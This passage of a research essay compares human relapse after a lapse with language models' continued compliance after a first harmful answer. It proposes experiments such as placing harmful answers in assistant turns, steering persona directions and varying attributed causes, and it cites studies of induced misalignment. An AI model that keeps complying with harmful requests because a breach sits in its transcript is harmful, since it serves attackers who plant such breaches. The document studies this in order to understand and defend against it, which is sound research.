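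According to Kirchner, Marlatt compared the reaction to a lapse with cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant state that people try to escape. Self-perception, by contrast, requires only an inference, so it is easier to apply to a language model. It could explain how GPT-4o's opinion of Putin might change after an essay without the model feeling any discomfort.

In 2004 the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole used the same inference to explain why people keep personal rules. In their model, people are unsure how much willpower they have, and they remember what they did better than how strongly they were tempted. After a lapse, they therefore infer that they are probably the sort of person who gives in, which leaves them less reason to make an effort the next time.

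Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong-willed people who try to resist succeed 90% of the time and weak-willed people 30% of the time. Someone who thinks they have a 70% chance of being strong-willed expects to succeed 72% of the time. After one failure, the chance that they are strong-willed drops to 25% and their expected success rate to 45%. If they think trying is worthwhile only when success is more likely than failure, they stop trying, so a single lapse leads to a relapse.

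People who foresee this have a reason to refuse one cigarette beyond the harm it would do, because refusing protects their confidence that they can refuse the next. Bénabou and Tirole also show that fear of setting a precedent can make rules too rigid, so that a thrifty person becomes a miser or a hard worker can't stop working.

The calculation is the same as in the character-inference formula, with willpower in place of scruples, but the belief affects behaviour differently. The person in the economists' model uses the lower estimate of their willpower to decide whether trying is worthwhile, and could expect to fail but try anyway. On the simplest version of the character-inference account, a model's prediction of what a less scrupulous assistant would say determines its own next words, so it has no equivalent of trying anyway. Models that reason before they answer may come closer, since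 they can write that the earlier answer was a mistake and then refuse.

The deterrent is also missing. A model would have it if it refused the first harmful request partly because complying would make the next one harder to refuse. None of the three accounts of why models keep complying after a first harmful answer includes such foresight.

The economists' assumption about memory only partly fits a language model. A transcript contains the harmful answer but does not record how close the model came to refusing. However, when the model processes the transcript again, it recalculates what it would have predicted at the point where the answer began. If refusal had a 95% probability there, the model could in principle use this to treat the harmful answer as a fluke. A smoker, by contrast, may have forgotten how close they came to saying no.

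### Relapse without a change of self-image

Explanations of human relapse differ in much the same way as explanations of why models keep complying after a first harmful answer. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors* contrasts traditional theories, which attribute relapse to craving or withdrawal, with theories such as Marlatt's, which emphasise thoughts and situations. Under the traditional theories, one cigarette can lead to the next regardless of what the smoker concludes about themselves.

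Kirchner describes several ways this could happen. A small dose of a drug may set off a desire for more, which researchers call priming. The smoker may want relief from withdrawal. The dose may also restart a learned routine without the smoker being aware of it, which is perhaps the closest human parallel to plain continuation. *Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction* proposes that the brain gradually adapts to abstinence in ways that hold craving down. On this account, the first cigarette suppresses craving further, and the brain compensates by undoing those adaptations. Craving then returns, perhaps almost as strong as on the day the smoker quit.

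Kirchner's data allow a rough comparison between the effects of nicotine and self-image. His participants were randomly assigned to a nicotine patch or a placebo in a clinical trial. The nicotine patch cut the rate at which one lapse followed another by about half. It also raised confidence after a lapse by 0.66 points, but had no detectable effect on guilt, self-blame or the other reactions. If each point of confidence lowers the rate of lapses by 5% to 7%, the patch's effect on confidence would explain a reduction of only 3% to 5%. Most of its benefit would then have come from something else. The estimate is crude, because the figures come from separate analyses and a single rating may measure confidence poorly, but it allows for a large effect from causes other than a change in self-image.

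Some evidence also counts against simple versions of the drug and cue explanations. If a larger dose primed a smoker more strongly, smoking more during a lapse should have brought the next lapse sooner. In Kirchner's data, each extra cigarette went with a 7% lower rate of lapsing again, perhaps because the smoker was satisfied for longer. In *Smoker reactivity to cues*, Shiffman, Dunbar and colleagues (2013) found that pictures of cigarettes increased craving in 207 daily smokers but did not change how likely they were to smoke or how much they smoked. But these people were free to smoke, and cues may matter more to someone trying to stop.

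People probably relapse in more than one way. *Rationalizations and identity conflict following smoking relapse* describes paths from lapse to relapse ranging from a rapid return to smoking to a struggle of weeks or months. A language model could therefore resemble a smoker who lights a second cigarette out of habit but not one who has lost faith in their willpower.

### The comparison step by step

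The three accounts of post-breach compliance agree with the human sequence at different points:

| Human sequence | Continuation account | Character-inference account | Own-act account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Post-training makes refusals likely | The Assistant is probably scrupulous | The model represents itself as scrupulous |
| Lapse | Harmful text enters the context | The Assistant gives a harmful answer | The model gives a harmful answer and treats it as its own |
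| Explanation | None | This assistant is less scrupulous than expected | I am less scrupulous than expected |
| Guilt and lost confidence | None | At most, part of the character | A lower estimate of itself, with or without guilt |
| Relapse | The text continues in the same pattern | The model writes what such an assistant would say | The model acts on its new view of itself |

On the continuation account, the model's behavior resembles human lapse and relapse mainly in outcome, in that a first violation makes a second more likely. The resemblance might extend to habit. Where safety training is shallow, a chat model's predictions deep inside a harmful answer are close to those of its base model, which may have complied with most harmful requests. The training mainly changes how answers begin, and the old tendency survives, much as a smoking habit can survive weeks of abstinence. But smokers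 acquire the habit by smoking repeatedly and feeling the rewards, whereas the base model acquired its tendency by learning to predict what other people had written.

Under character inference, the resemblance could be closer but still superficial. Novels, memoirs and advice columns contain many people who slip once, despair and give up. A model that has learned how these stories go could produce the lapse, the despair and the relapse in the right order without undergoing any of them, just as a sober novelist can write a convincing drunk. The match would not be a coincidence, since human relapses helped to shape the stories, but the model would only be reproducing how relapse is depicted.

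Where popular beliefs about relapse seem to be wrong, researchers can test whether a model's behavior is closer to those beliefs or to what people actually do. Many people think that breaking a diet leads to overeating, but Tomiyama and colleagues found no sign of this in daily life. Smokers who have relapsed tend to remember blaming themselves, yet in Kirchner's diary data self-blame was associated with slower lapsing. A model that learned about relapse from human writing should reproduce the popular beliefs. If a self-reproachful apology after a harmful answer made another harmful answer more likely, the model's behavior would be closer to the popular belief than to the behavior of Kirchner's smokers.

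On the own-act account, the model and the person make the same inference. How much this adds to character inference depends on whether Bem was right. If people learn about themselves as a stranger would, then a person's conclusion from their own lapse is also an inference about a character, namely themselves. It is still unclear whether the Assistant stands in the same relation to the model. G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claimed text as its own when it fitted the Assistant's voice, which suggests some such relation, but not that the model draws moral conclusions from what it claims.

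Blandfort and Pawar found that a different model, given a record of a model's behaviour, predicted that behaviour at least as well as the model itself did. This apparent failure of self-knowledge is consistent with Bem's self-perception theory, which gives people no advantage over a well-informed stranger either. The finding that a model's own record helped it no more than another model's record did is harder to reconcile with the theory, because someone who learns from their own conduct should learn most from their own record.

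For the resemblance to be more than superficial, it should meet four conditions:

- **Mediation.** The harmful answer makes another more likely by changing a conclusion about who gave it. If the conclusion is held steady and the increase remains, the shared step is missing.
- **Sensitivity to excuses.** A good reason for the breach weakens the conclusion, as inoculation prompting appears to do in training.
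- **Reach.** The conclusion affects requests on other subjects and lasts beyond the next answer.
- **Self-reference.** The conclusion concerns whoever will answer next. A harmful answer that the user quotes from another assistant should have less effect.

These four conditions are demanding even for people. Kirchner's patch results suggest that much of human lapsing has little to do with changes in confidence. In the study by Shiffman and colleagues, the causes that smokers named hardly affected their reactions. Herman and Mack's dieters overate even though they had an excuse. A model that met all four conditions would fit Marlatt and Gordon's theory better than many people who lapse do.

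### What none of the accounts supplies

Marlatt and Witkiewitz describe the abstinence violation effect as a reaction to breaking a self-imposed rule. A language model's developers chose its rules, and it has made no vow to follow them. The closest it comes to a vow in a conversation is a refusal. If commitment is important, a harmful answer should have more effect if the model refused first. But inference about the self does not require a vow. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, giving in shows how well a person resists temptation, and it would show this even if a doctor had set the rule.

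No account of post-breach compliance gives reason to think that the model feels guilt, either. A model may apologise, but this is weak evidence of guilt because its training text contains many apologies. In Marlatt and Gordon's sequence, guilt matters partly because drinking or smoking relieves it, and a further harmful answer would give a model no such relief. This difference weakens the resemblance less than one might expect, because Kirchner found that rising guilt went with slower lapsing. If guilt does protect people, a model without it lacks one restraint on relapse, but the rest of the mechanism is still in place.

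The comparison is harder to sustain without craving. A low opinion of oneself leads to a particular act only when something already pulls towards that act. Someone who has never wanted a cigarette doesn't start smoking because they discover they are weak-willed. In a conversation, the pull comes from the user's request and from the model's training to be helpful. Gilg and colleagues showed that a direction representing preferences can also affect compliance in Gemma, but nobody has shown that a breach strengthens it. Craving can return hours later when nobody is offering a cigarette, which a user's request can't replicate, so the likeness to nicotine addiction is weak whichever account is right. The likeness to a broken diet or a broken promise is closer, because an immediate temptation can be enough to cause those lapses.

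Finally, people remember their lapses. Kirchner's smokers went an average of nearly two days between one lapse and the next, and a cigarette on Saturday could still affect what they thought of themselves on Monday. Within a conversation, the transcript can serve as the model's memory, which is enough for it to make an inference about itself. A new conversation normally starts without that transcript, so the model returns to its usual behaviour without having to work at recovery. For a person, relapse can undo months of work and last for years. A model's lapses could also last longer if a product carries notes between conversations and those notes mention the harmful answer.

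## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Most studies relevant to continued compliance after a first harmful answer were designed to answer other questions. Five experiments that test this effect directly could better distinguish the explanations, and researchers have already run parts of several of them.

All five experiments start from the matched conversations described earlier, one with a harmful first answer and one with a harmless one, both followed by the same new request. Each experiment changes one thing, such as who appears to have given the first answer, and tests whether the rise in rule-breaking also changes.

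### Harmless rules as stand-ins

Researchers can run these experiments with harmless rules, such as telling a model to answer only in English or never to write in capital letters, and study what happens after it breaks them. Tan and colleagues used Spanish and capitals this way in their training experiments. Because such rules require no dangerous requests or harmful answers, researchers can run thousands of conversations and publish all of them.

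A simple program can also score compliance with such rules almost perfectly, but harmfulness is harder to score. Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers were misaligned. A person who checked 80 of the outputs, a sample that deliberately included difficult cases, agreed with all 14 that the judge had flagged and found 20 more misaligned answers that it had missed.

Harmless rules also avoid a problem with plainly dangerous requests, which models may refuse so reliably that a moderate push would have no visible effect. With a rule about which language to use, the experimenter can adjust the pressure to break it, for example by having the user write in Spanish, until the model breaks the rule in a few per cent of conversations.

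A reply in the wrong language reveals little about an assistant's character beyond some carelessness with instructions. If one Spanish reply leads to another, copying explains it easily, and character inference adds almost nothing. Some tests therefore need a mildly moral rule, such as not to flatter people or not to repeat something told in confidence. An assistant that praises a bad poem when the user has asked for an honest opinion has shown some insincerity, and an insincere assistant might also hide its own mistakes.

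It is not always obvious whether a rule is morally neutral. Tan and colleagues found that training a model only on odd tastes in music and art could make it misaligned. So before the experiment, people who will not see the results should rate how much breaking each rule reveals about whoever breaks it.

Results with stand-in rules may not carry over to dangerous requests, because developers train models much more heavily to refuse those. A final check could use established test requests and record only the probability that the model opens with a refusal, without generating an answer.

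### Who gave the first answer

The authorship design presents the breach in four ways:

- The tested model wrote it, in its own turn.
- Another model wrote it, and the experimenter placed it in the assistant's turn.
- The user quotes it.
- A different, named assistant gave it, for example one that handled the conversation before the tested model took over.

The experiment measures how much more often the model breaks rules on the next request after a harmful passage than after a harmless one from the same speaker. The strict continuation account predicts the same increase in all four cases. Only the own-act account predicts a larger increase after the model's own answer than after another model's answer in the same turn.

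Models assign higher probability to their own text than to other text, so the experimenter has to rule out predictability as the reason for any difference. Both models can write many versions of the breach, and the experimenter can keep pairs with the same average log-probability per token under the tested model. But if a model recognises its own writing by its high probability, matching removes that clue, and the own-act account would then predict no difference. The experiment should therefore also include unmatched pairs. A difference that appears only in those would suggest that predictability is responsible, whether or not the model has a concept of authorship.

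Matched passages can still differ in other ways, such as how persuasive they are. Letting both models read both passages deals with this. If model A's passage raises rule-breaking by 12 points in A and 8 in B, while B's passage raises it by 8 in A and 12 in B, neither passage is simply the stronger one. (These figures are invented.)

Li and colleagues edited the self-index to change the apparent source of a message without changing its text. When they gave assistant messages the index values of user messages, models claimed those messages as their own less often, at most 7% of the time across seven setups with six models. The reverse edit made models claim user messages as their own, although in the weakest case it closed only 9% of the gap. Li and colleagues did not test whether their edits change rule-breaking. An experimenter could apply the reverse edit to a rule-breaking answer that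 the user quotes and see whether it increases later compliance more than the unedited quote does.

The main confound is that changing the speaker also changes other things. A user who quotes a rule-breaking answer may seem to want another, so the quotation has to be as neutral as possible. Formatting also matters. The software for Qwen3.8-27B normally adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages, and when Li and colleagues left it out, the probability that the model claimed such a message as its own fell from 79% to 10%. A new name may also fail to create a new speaker, since G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claims text in a voice close to the Assistant's as its own even when it wrote the text as another persona.

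Liu and colleagues ran part of this design. They put the same harmful advice either in earlier assistant turns or in the output of a tool (an external program whose results the model can read), then asked questions on other subjects. Unless asked to continue the pattern, the models gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time in both cases. When asked to continue it, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about equally often from both sources. xAI's Grok 4.1 did so in 35.2% of cases when harmful financial advice was in the assistant turns and in 1.0% when it was in the tool output. But the experimenters had inserted all of the advice, so the results don't show whether a model responds differently to advice it actually wrote.

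### Whether one kind of breach leads to another

In the transfer design, the assistant breaks one rule, and the next request tests whether it will break a different one. The two requests can be similar in wording, in the trait that complying would suggest the assistant has, in both, or in neither.

For example, after the assistant has flattered a bad poem, the user might ask for an honest opinion of a bad short story, which is a similar subject and also tests honesty. A request to copy out the poem without capital letters has a similar subject but tests a rule unrelated to honesty. A question about whether the assistant really checked a calculation has a different subject but still tests honesty. A formatting rule in a conversation about train times has a different subject and doesn't test honesty.

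Cases that resemble the first breach in only one respect can distinguish text continuation from character inference. If the model is continuing text, the breach should affect copying out the poem more than answering the question about the calculation. If it is inferring a character, the breach should affect the answer about the calculation more. The own-act account makes the same prediction as character inference. On the permission account, the breach should not make the model more likely to claim falsely that it checked the calculation, because the user is asking for the truth.

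The people who rate the breaches beforehand should also estimate how often someone who flatters would lie about having checked their work, and how often the same person would ignore a formatting rule.

The main confound is that, after one breach, a model might give less weight to its instructions in general, which would increase every kind of rule-breaking. The formatting rule in the conversation about trains tests for this. If the breach increases violations of that rule as much as it increases dishonesty about the calculation, the model has not specifically inferred that it is insincere, although it might still have inferred that it is an assistant that disregards instructions.

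La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) ran the closest published experiment, reported in *Echoes of Deeds*. They told eight small open-weight models to act as a named person, described something good, neutral or bad that the person had done, and then offered an unrelated choice. In one case, the person had received €30 by mistake and could return all, half or none of it. Because the choice stayed the same, any change in the answer came from the described history.

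The most moral option was up to 15.4 percentage points more likely after a good history than after a bad one, and the effect was statistically clear in five of the eight models. Most of this effect came from the good deeds. Bad deeds had little effect on most models, and one, Ministral 8B, leaned towards the moral option after them. When La Cava and Tagarelli attributed the history to somebody else, its effect shrank in four models, but it still shifted the choices of three.

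The weak effect of bad deeds counts somewhat against the idea that one breach leads to a different kind of breach by changing the character the model infers. This is not strong evidence, because the prompt described the deeds as a person's rather than as the assistant's own earlier answers, and the largest models had only nine billion parameters.

Several examples can have a broader effect than one described deed, though a breach is only one example. In Gemini, Liu and colleagues found a gap between harmful examples and harmful documents that remained even on questions unrelated to money, health, physical danger or crime (28.6% against 1.1% for financial advice).

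### What caused the breach

After the breach, the attribution design adds a sentence that gives the cause. The cause can be internal or external, lasting or passing, and general or specific, which makes eight versions. For a breach of the flattery rule, the internal, lasting and general version might read, "That happened because you always care more about pleasing people than honesty." The external, passing and specific version might read, "That happened because my message lost its second half on this occasion." Both sentences have twelve words.

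The experiment should use three measures, one for each dimension. If the character-inference account is right, an internal cause should increase rule-breaking on the next similar request. A general cause should also increase it on an unrelated request, and a lasting cause should keep it higher after, say, ten harmless exchanges. The own-act account predicts the same effects, but stronger ones when the model itself wrote the breach. If the model is only continuing text, the cause should make no difference. Under the permission account, a cause matters only if it reveals what the user wants, so the lost half of the message might have a large effect.

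A sentence describing a cause can also act as an instruction, which confounds the experiment. Telling a model that it always flatters people may produce flattery without any breach. This effect can be large. In an experiment described in *Conditional misalignment*, models trained with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person claimed to be Hitler 90% of the time with that instruction and never without it. The experimenter should therefore also give the same eight descriptions of the assistant or the situation after a harmless answer, and count only the additional effect after a breach.

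Any comment on a breach may also seem like criticism. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes two-turn conversations in which the user neutrally asked the agent to double-check its first answer. Many agents that had broken a rule then went back to following it, but GLM, a model from Zhipu AI, tended to keep breaking rules and to abandon answers that had followed them. The eight versions should therefore be equally critical in tone, and a ninth should comment on the breach without giving a cause.

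In the same experiment, models defended rule-keeping answers better when they had given them despite pressure from the user. Character inference would predict this, since keeping a rule under pressure reveals more about an assistant than keeping it without pressure. But the models that kept the rule under pressure may have been those already most inclined to keep it. Assigning the causes at random avoids this problem.

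None of the studies described so far supplies a cause after a breach and then measures the next answer. The closest are the training experiments by Tan and colleagues, which include a placebo instruction with nearly the same wording, and the experiments in which GPT-4o wrote essays either under orders or by choice.

### Holding the persona steady

The mediation design measures the mediated share defined earlier. In an invented example, the model breaks a rule in 3% of conversations without a breach, in 30% with one, and in 12% when the breach stays in the transcript but the experimenter holds the persona representation at its earlier level. The mediated share is then

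(30 − 12) / (30 − 3) = 18 / 27 = 2/3.

Lu and colleagues kept the reading on their Assistant Axis from falling below a minimum, but to measure mediation an experimenter needs to restore the value it would have had without the breach. The method that Li and colleagues used to change the apparent source of a message can do this. The experimenter first runs the conversation without a breach and stores the activations at every token of the new request. In the conversation with the breach, each activation *h* at the same token then becomes

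*h* − P*h* + P*h*₀,

where *h*₀ is the stored activation and P keeps only the part that lies along the chosen persona directions. The rest of the activation stays as it was.

The new request is identical in both conversations, so its tokens match one to one, but the two answers soon differ. The breach is also still in the transcript, so the model can infer the persona from it again as it writes. The experiment is therefore cleanest when the first word or two of the answer show whether the model is keeping the rule.

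The mediated share also depends on which directions the experimenter holds fixed. In the three models Lu and colleagues studied, it took 4 to 19 dimensions to capture 70% of the variation between roles. If the experimenter holds only one fixed, the model can still represent a different speaker along the others, and the share will be too low. Holding many more fixed may remove information about the topic or the request, which would make the share too high.

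The main confound is that an intervention can lower the rate of rule-breaking without blocking the mechanism by which the breach raised it. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of context and steering add up, so an edit that pushes the model towards its usual persona might bring the rate down from 30% to 12% even if the breach works entirely through copying. An edit that garbles the answers or makes the model refuse everything would also lower the rate.

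One way to check whether a direction in a model causes a behaviour is to compare steering along it with steering along random directions. Liu and colleagues found a direction in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, that reflected the combination of harmful examples and a request to continue them. Steering against it lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, depending on the steering strength, but steering along random directions produced rates between 6% and 22%. They concluded that they had no evidence that the direction caused the behaviour.

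Another check is whether the edit is specific. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models defer to sources marked as verified only because the assistant persona makes them follow instructions. Removing the persona direction did not reduce the deference. The study also removed any overlap with the persona direction from its authority direction. A mediation test could similarly remove any overlap with the refusal direction from the persona directions, and confirm that the edited model still answers ordinary questions correctly.

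The experimenter can also reverse the test by putting the persona values from after the breach into a conversation without one. If the representation carries the effect, rule-breaking should rise, but it may rise less than the two-thirds figure suggests. In log odds, going from 3% to 30% is an increase of 2.63, and holding the persona steady removes 1.15 of it, or 44%. Adding 1.15 to the log odds of a model that starts at 3% brings it only to about 9%, a rise of 6 points out of the original 27. The same representation could seem to explain two thirds of the effect or less than a quarter, depending on the direction of the test, so researchers should report all the rates as well as the share.

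La Cava and Tagarelli ran something like this reverse test. They derived a direction from the difference between good and neutral histories and added it to prompts with a neutral history. This raised the probability of the moral choice by up to 17.1 points, and subtracting the direction generally lowered it. They did not hold the direction steady while leaving a good or bad history in place, so their data don't show how much of the history's effect passes through the direction. The layer where the history was easiest to read was usually not the one they had chosen for steering, so an experimenter who picks the most readable layer may hold the persona steady at the wrong layer.

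Holding the persona steady should leave most of the rise in compliance if the continuation account is right, but remove much of it if either the character-inference or the own-act account is right. Mediation therefore cannot distinguish between the last two accounts.

### Following one model through training

The training-stage design repeats the other tests on successive versions of one model. OLMo-3, which G. and Lindsey followed through its post-training, is suitable because its developers have released a version from each stage.

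If the rise in compliance comes from continuing text, it should already occur in the base model. Character inference predicts this too, but it also predicts that the rise will depend on which speaker gave the first answer, even if both speakers are fictional people. The base model already seems to have some of what this requires. Lu and colleagues ran answers from the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through the base version and found nearly identical main dimensions of persona. Only the own-act account requires post-training to add something new, a larger effect of text that the model wrote itself.

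The main confound is that the versions of the model start with different rates of rule-breaking. Suppose a breach adds 2 to the log odds of rule-breaking in every version. A base model that breaks the rule 40% of the time would rise to 83%, and a post-trained model that breaks it 3% of the time would rise to 19%. The rates rise by 43 and 16 points, although the change in log odds is the same. Researchers should therefore compare log odds, or make the test easier or harder until the versions start at similar rates. A base model may also fail to follow a rule stated as an instruction, so its transcript should begin with several exchanges in which the assistant follows the rule.

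In a test on Llama-3.1-70B, G. and Lindsey supplied the opening of an answer, such as "Haggis is". The chat version was more uncertain about the rest of the answer when the user had asked for any food than when the user had asked for haggis. The base version was more uncertain when the user had asked for haggis. Post-training can thus reverse the effect of a piece of text, so a result from a base model may not hold for its chat version. The test did not involve breaking a rule.

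Qwen3.8-27B marks its own messages in its activations, but two earlier models with the same architecture do not. Li and colleagues suspect that the mark forms when developers use reinforcement learning to train models as agents, which have to distinguish their own records from everything else in the context. They propose testing this by comparing versions of a model from before and after such training. Repeating the authorship experiment on the same versions would show whether the effect of a breach changes when the mark appears.

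### How many conversations the tests need

Small differences between conditions require many conversations. To distinguish two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. For rates of 12% and 18%,

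*n* = 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.1476) / 0.0036 ≈ 550.

In the authorship design, each speaker also needs a harmless passage for comparison. If the compliance rate after a harmless passage is about 3%, detecting a 6-point difference between two speakers' increases in compliance requires about 680 conversations per condition. Four speakers with two passages each make eight conditions, or more than 5,400 conversations.

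The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, but conversations that use the same request tend to turn out alike. With ten conversations per request and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, the required number rises from 550 to about 1,050. Writing many requests is therefore better than rerunning a few. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by averaging repeated answers to the same question and calculating the uncertainty across questions and sets of examples.

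With open-weight models, researchers can save some of this effort by reading probabilities instead of counting answers. La Cava and Tagarelli compared the probabilities of the labels for three options, and Tan and colleagues measured how the probabilities of certain fixed answers changed during training. This removes the noise from random sampling, but results can still vary because the requests differ.

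Sample size is especially important when an account predicts no difference. If two conditions with 550 conversations each had the same rate of 15%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +4 points. That would rule out a large effect of the speaker but not a small one.

### What the results would rule out

| Design | Continuation account (strict form) | Character-inference account | Own-act account | Permission account |
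|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Same rise whoever gave the answer | Larger rise for answers in the assistant's turn, whichever model wrote them | Largest rise for answers the model wrote itself | Rise depends on what the user seems to want |
| Transfer | More rule-breaking on similarly worded requests | More breaches that suggest the same trait | Same as character inference | More of what the user seems to allow |
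| Attribution | The cause makes no difference | Larger rise after an internal cause, longer after a lasting one, broader after a general one | Same, but stronger for the model's own answer | Only causes that reveal the user's wishes matter |
| Mediation | Most of the rise remains | Much of the rise disappears | Much of the rise disappears | Most of the rise remains |
| Training stage | Rise already present in the base model | Rise already present in the base model and dependent on the speaker | Effect of authorship appears only after post-training | Rise present once the model can infer what users want |

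A larger rise in compliance when the harmful answer is in the assistant's turn than when it is elsewhere would refute only the strict continuation account. The attribution design better separates character inference from looser kinds of copying. If adding a sentence that blames the harmful answer on a temporary external cause reduces the rise, and the same sentence has no such effect after a harmless answer, copying can't easily explain the reduction.

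If rule-breaking spread according to wording rather than traits, and the supplied causes made no difference, that would be strong evidence against the character-inference account. A mediated share near zero would be weaker evidence, because the experimenter may have held the wrong directions fixed.

The own-act account would no longer stand as a separate explanation if a model's own answers had no more effect than another model's, with or without matching for surprise. This result would be informative only if the model can recognise its own messages. Li and colleagues took a similar precaution with their guessing game, deciding before they ran it to use only setups in which the model already behaved differently depending on who had written the message.

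Some results would fit two accounts, however large the experiment. If flattery led to lies about checking a calculation, and most of the effect disappeared when the experimenter held the persona steady, both character inference and the own-act account would explain the result. Only the authorship design could distinguish them. If a breach made the model more willing to grant requests of every kind, it might have inferred permission, or its tendency to refuse might have weakened directly. Having the user protest after half of the breaches, as suggested earlier, would help distinguish these two explanations.

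Researchers can also combine these designs when more than one account is partly right. In the mediation example, 9 points of the 27-percentage-point rise remained when the persona was held steady. Repeating the transfer test with the persona held steady would show whether the remaining rise is largest for similarly worded requests, as it should be if copying causes it.
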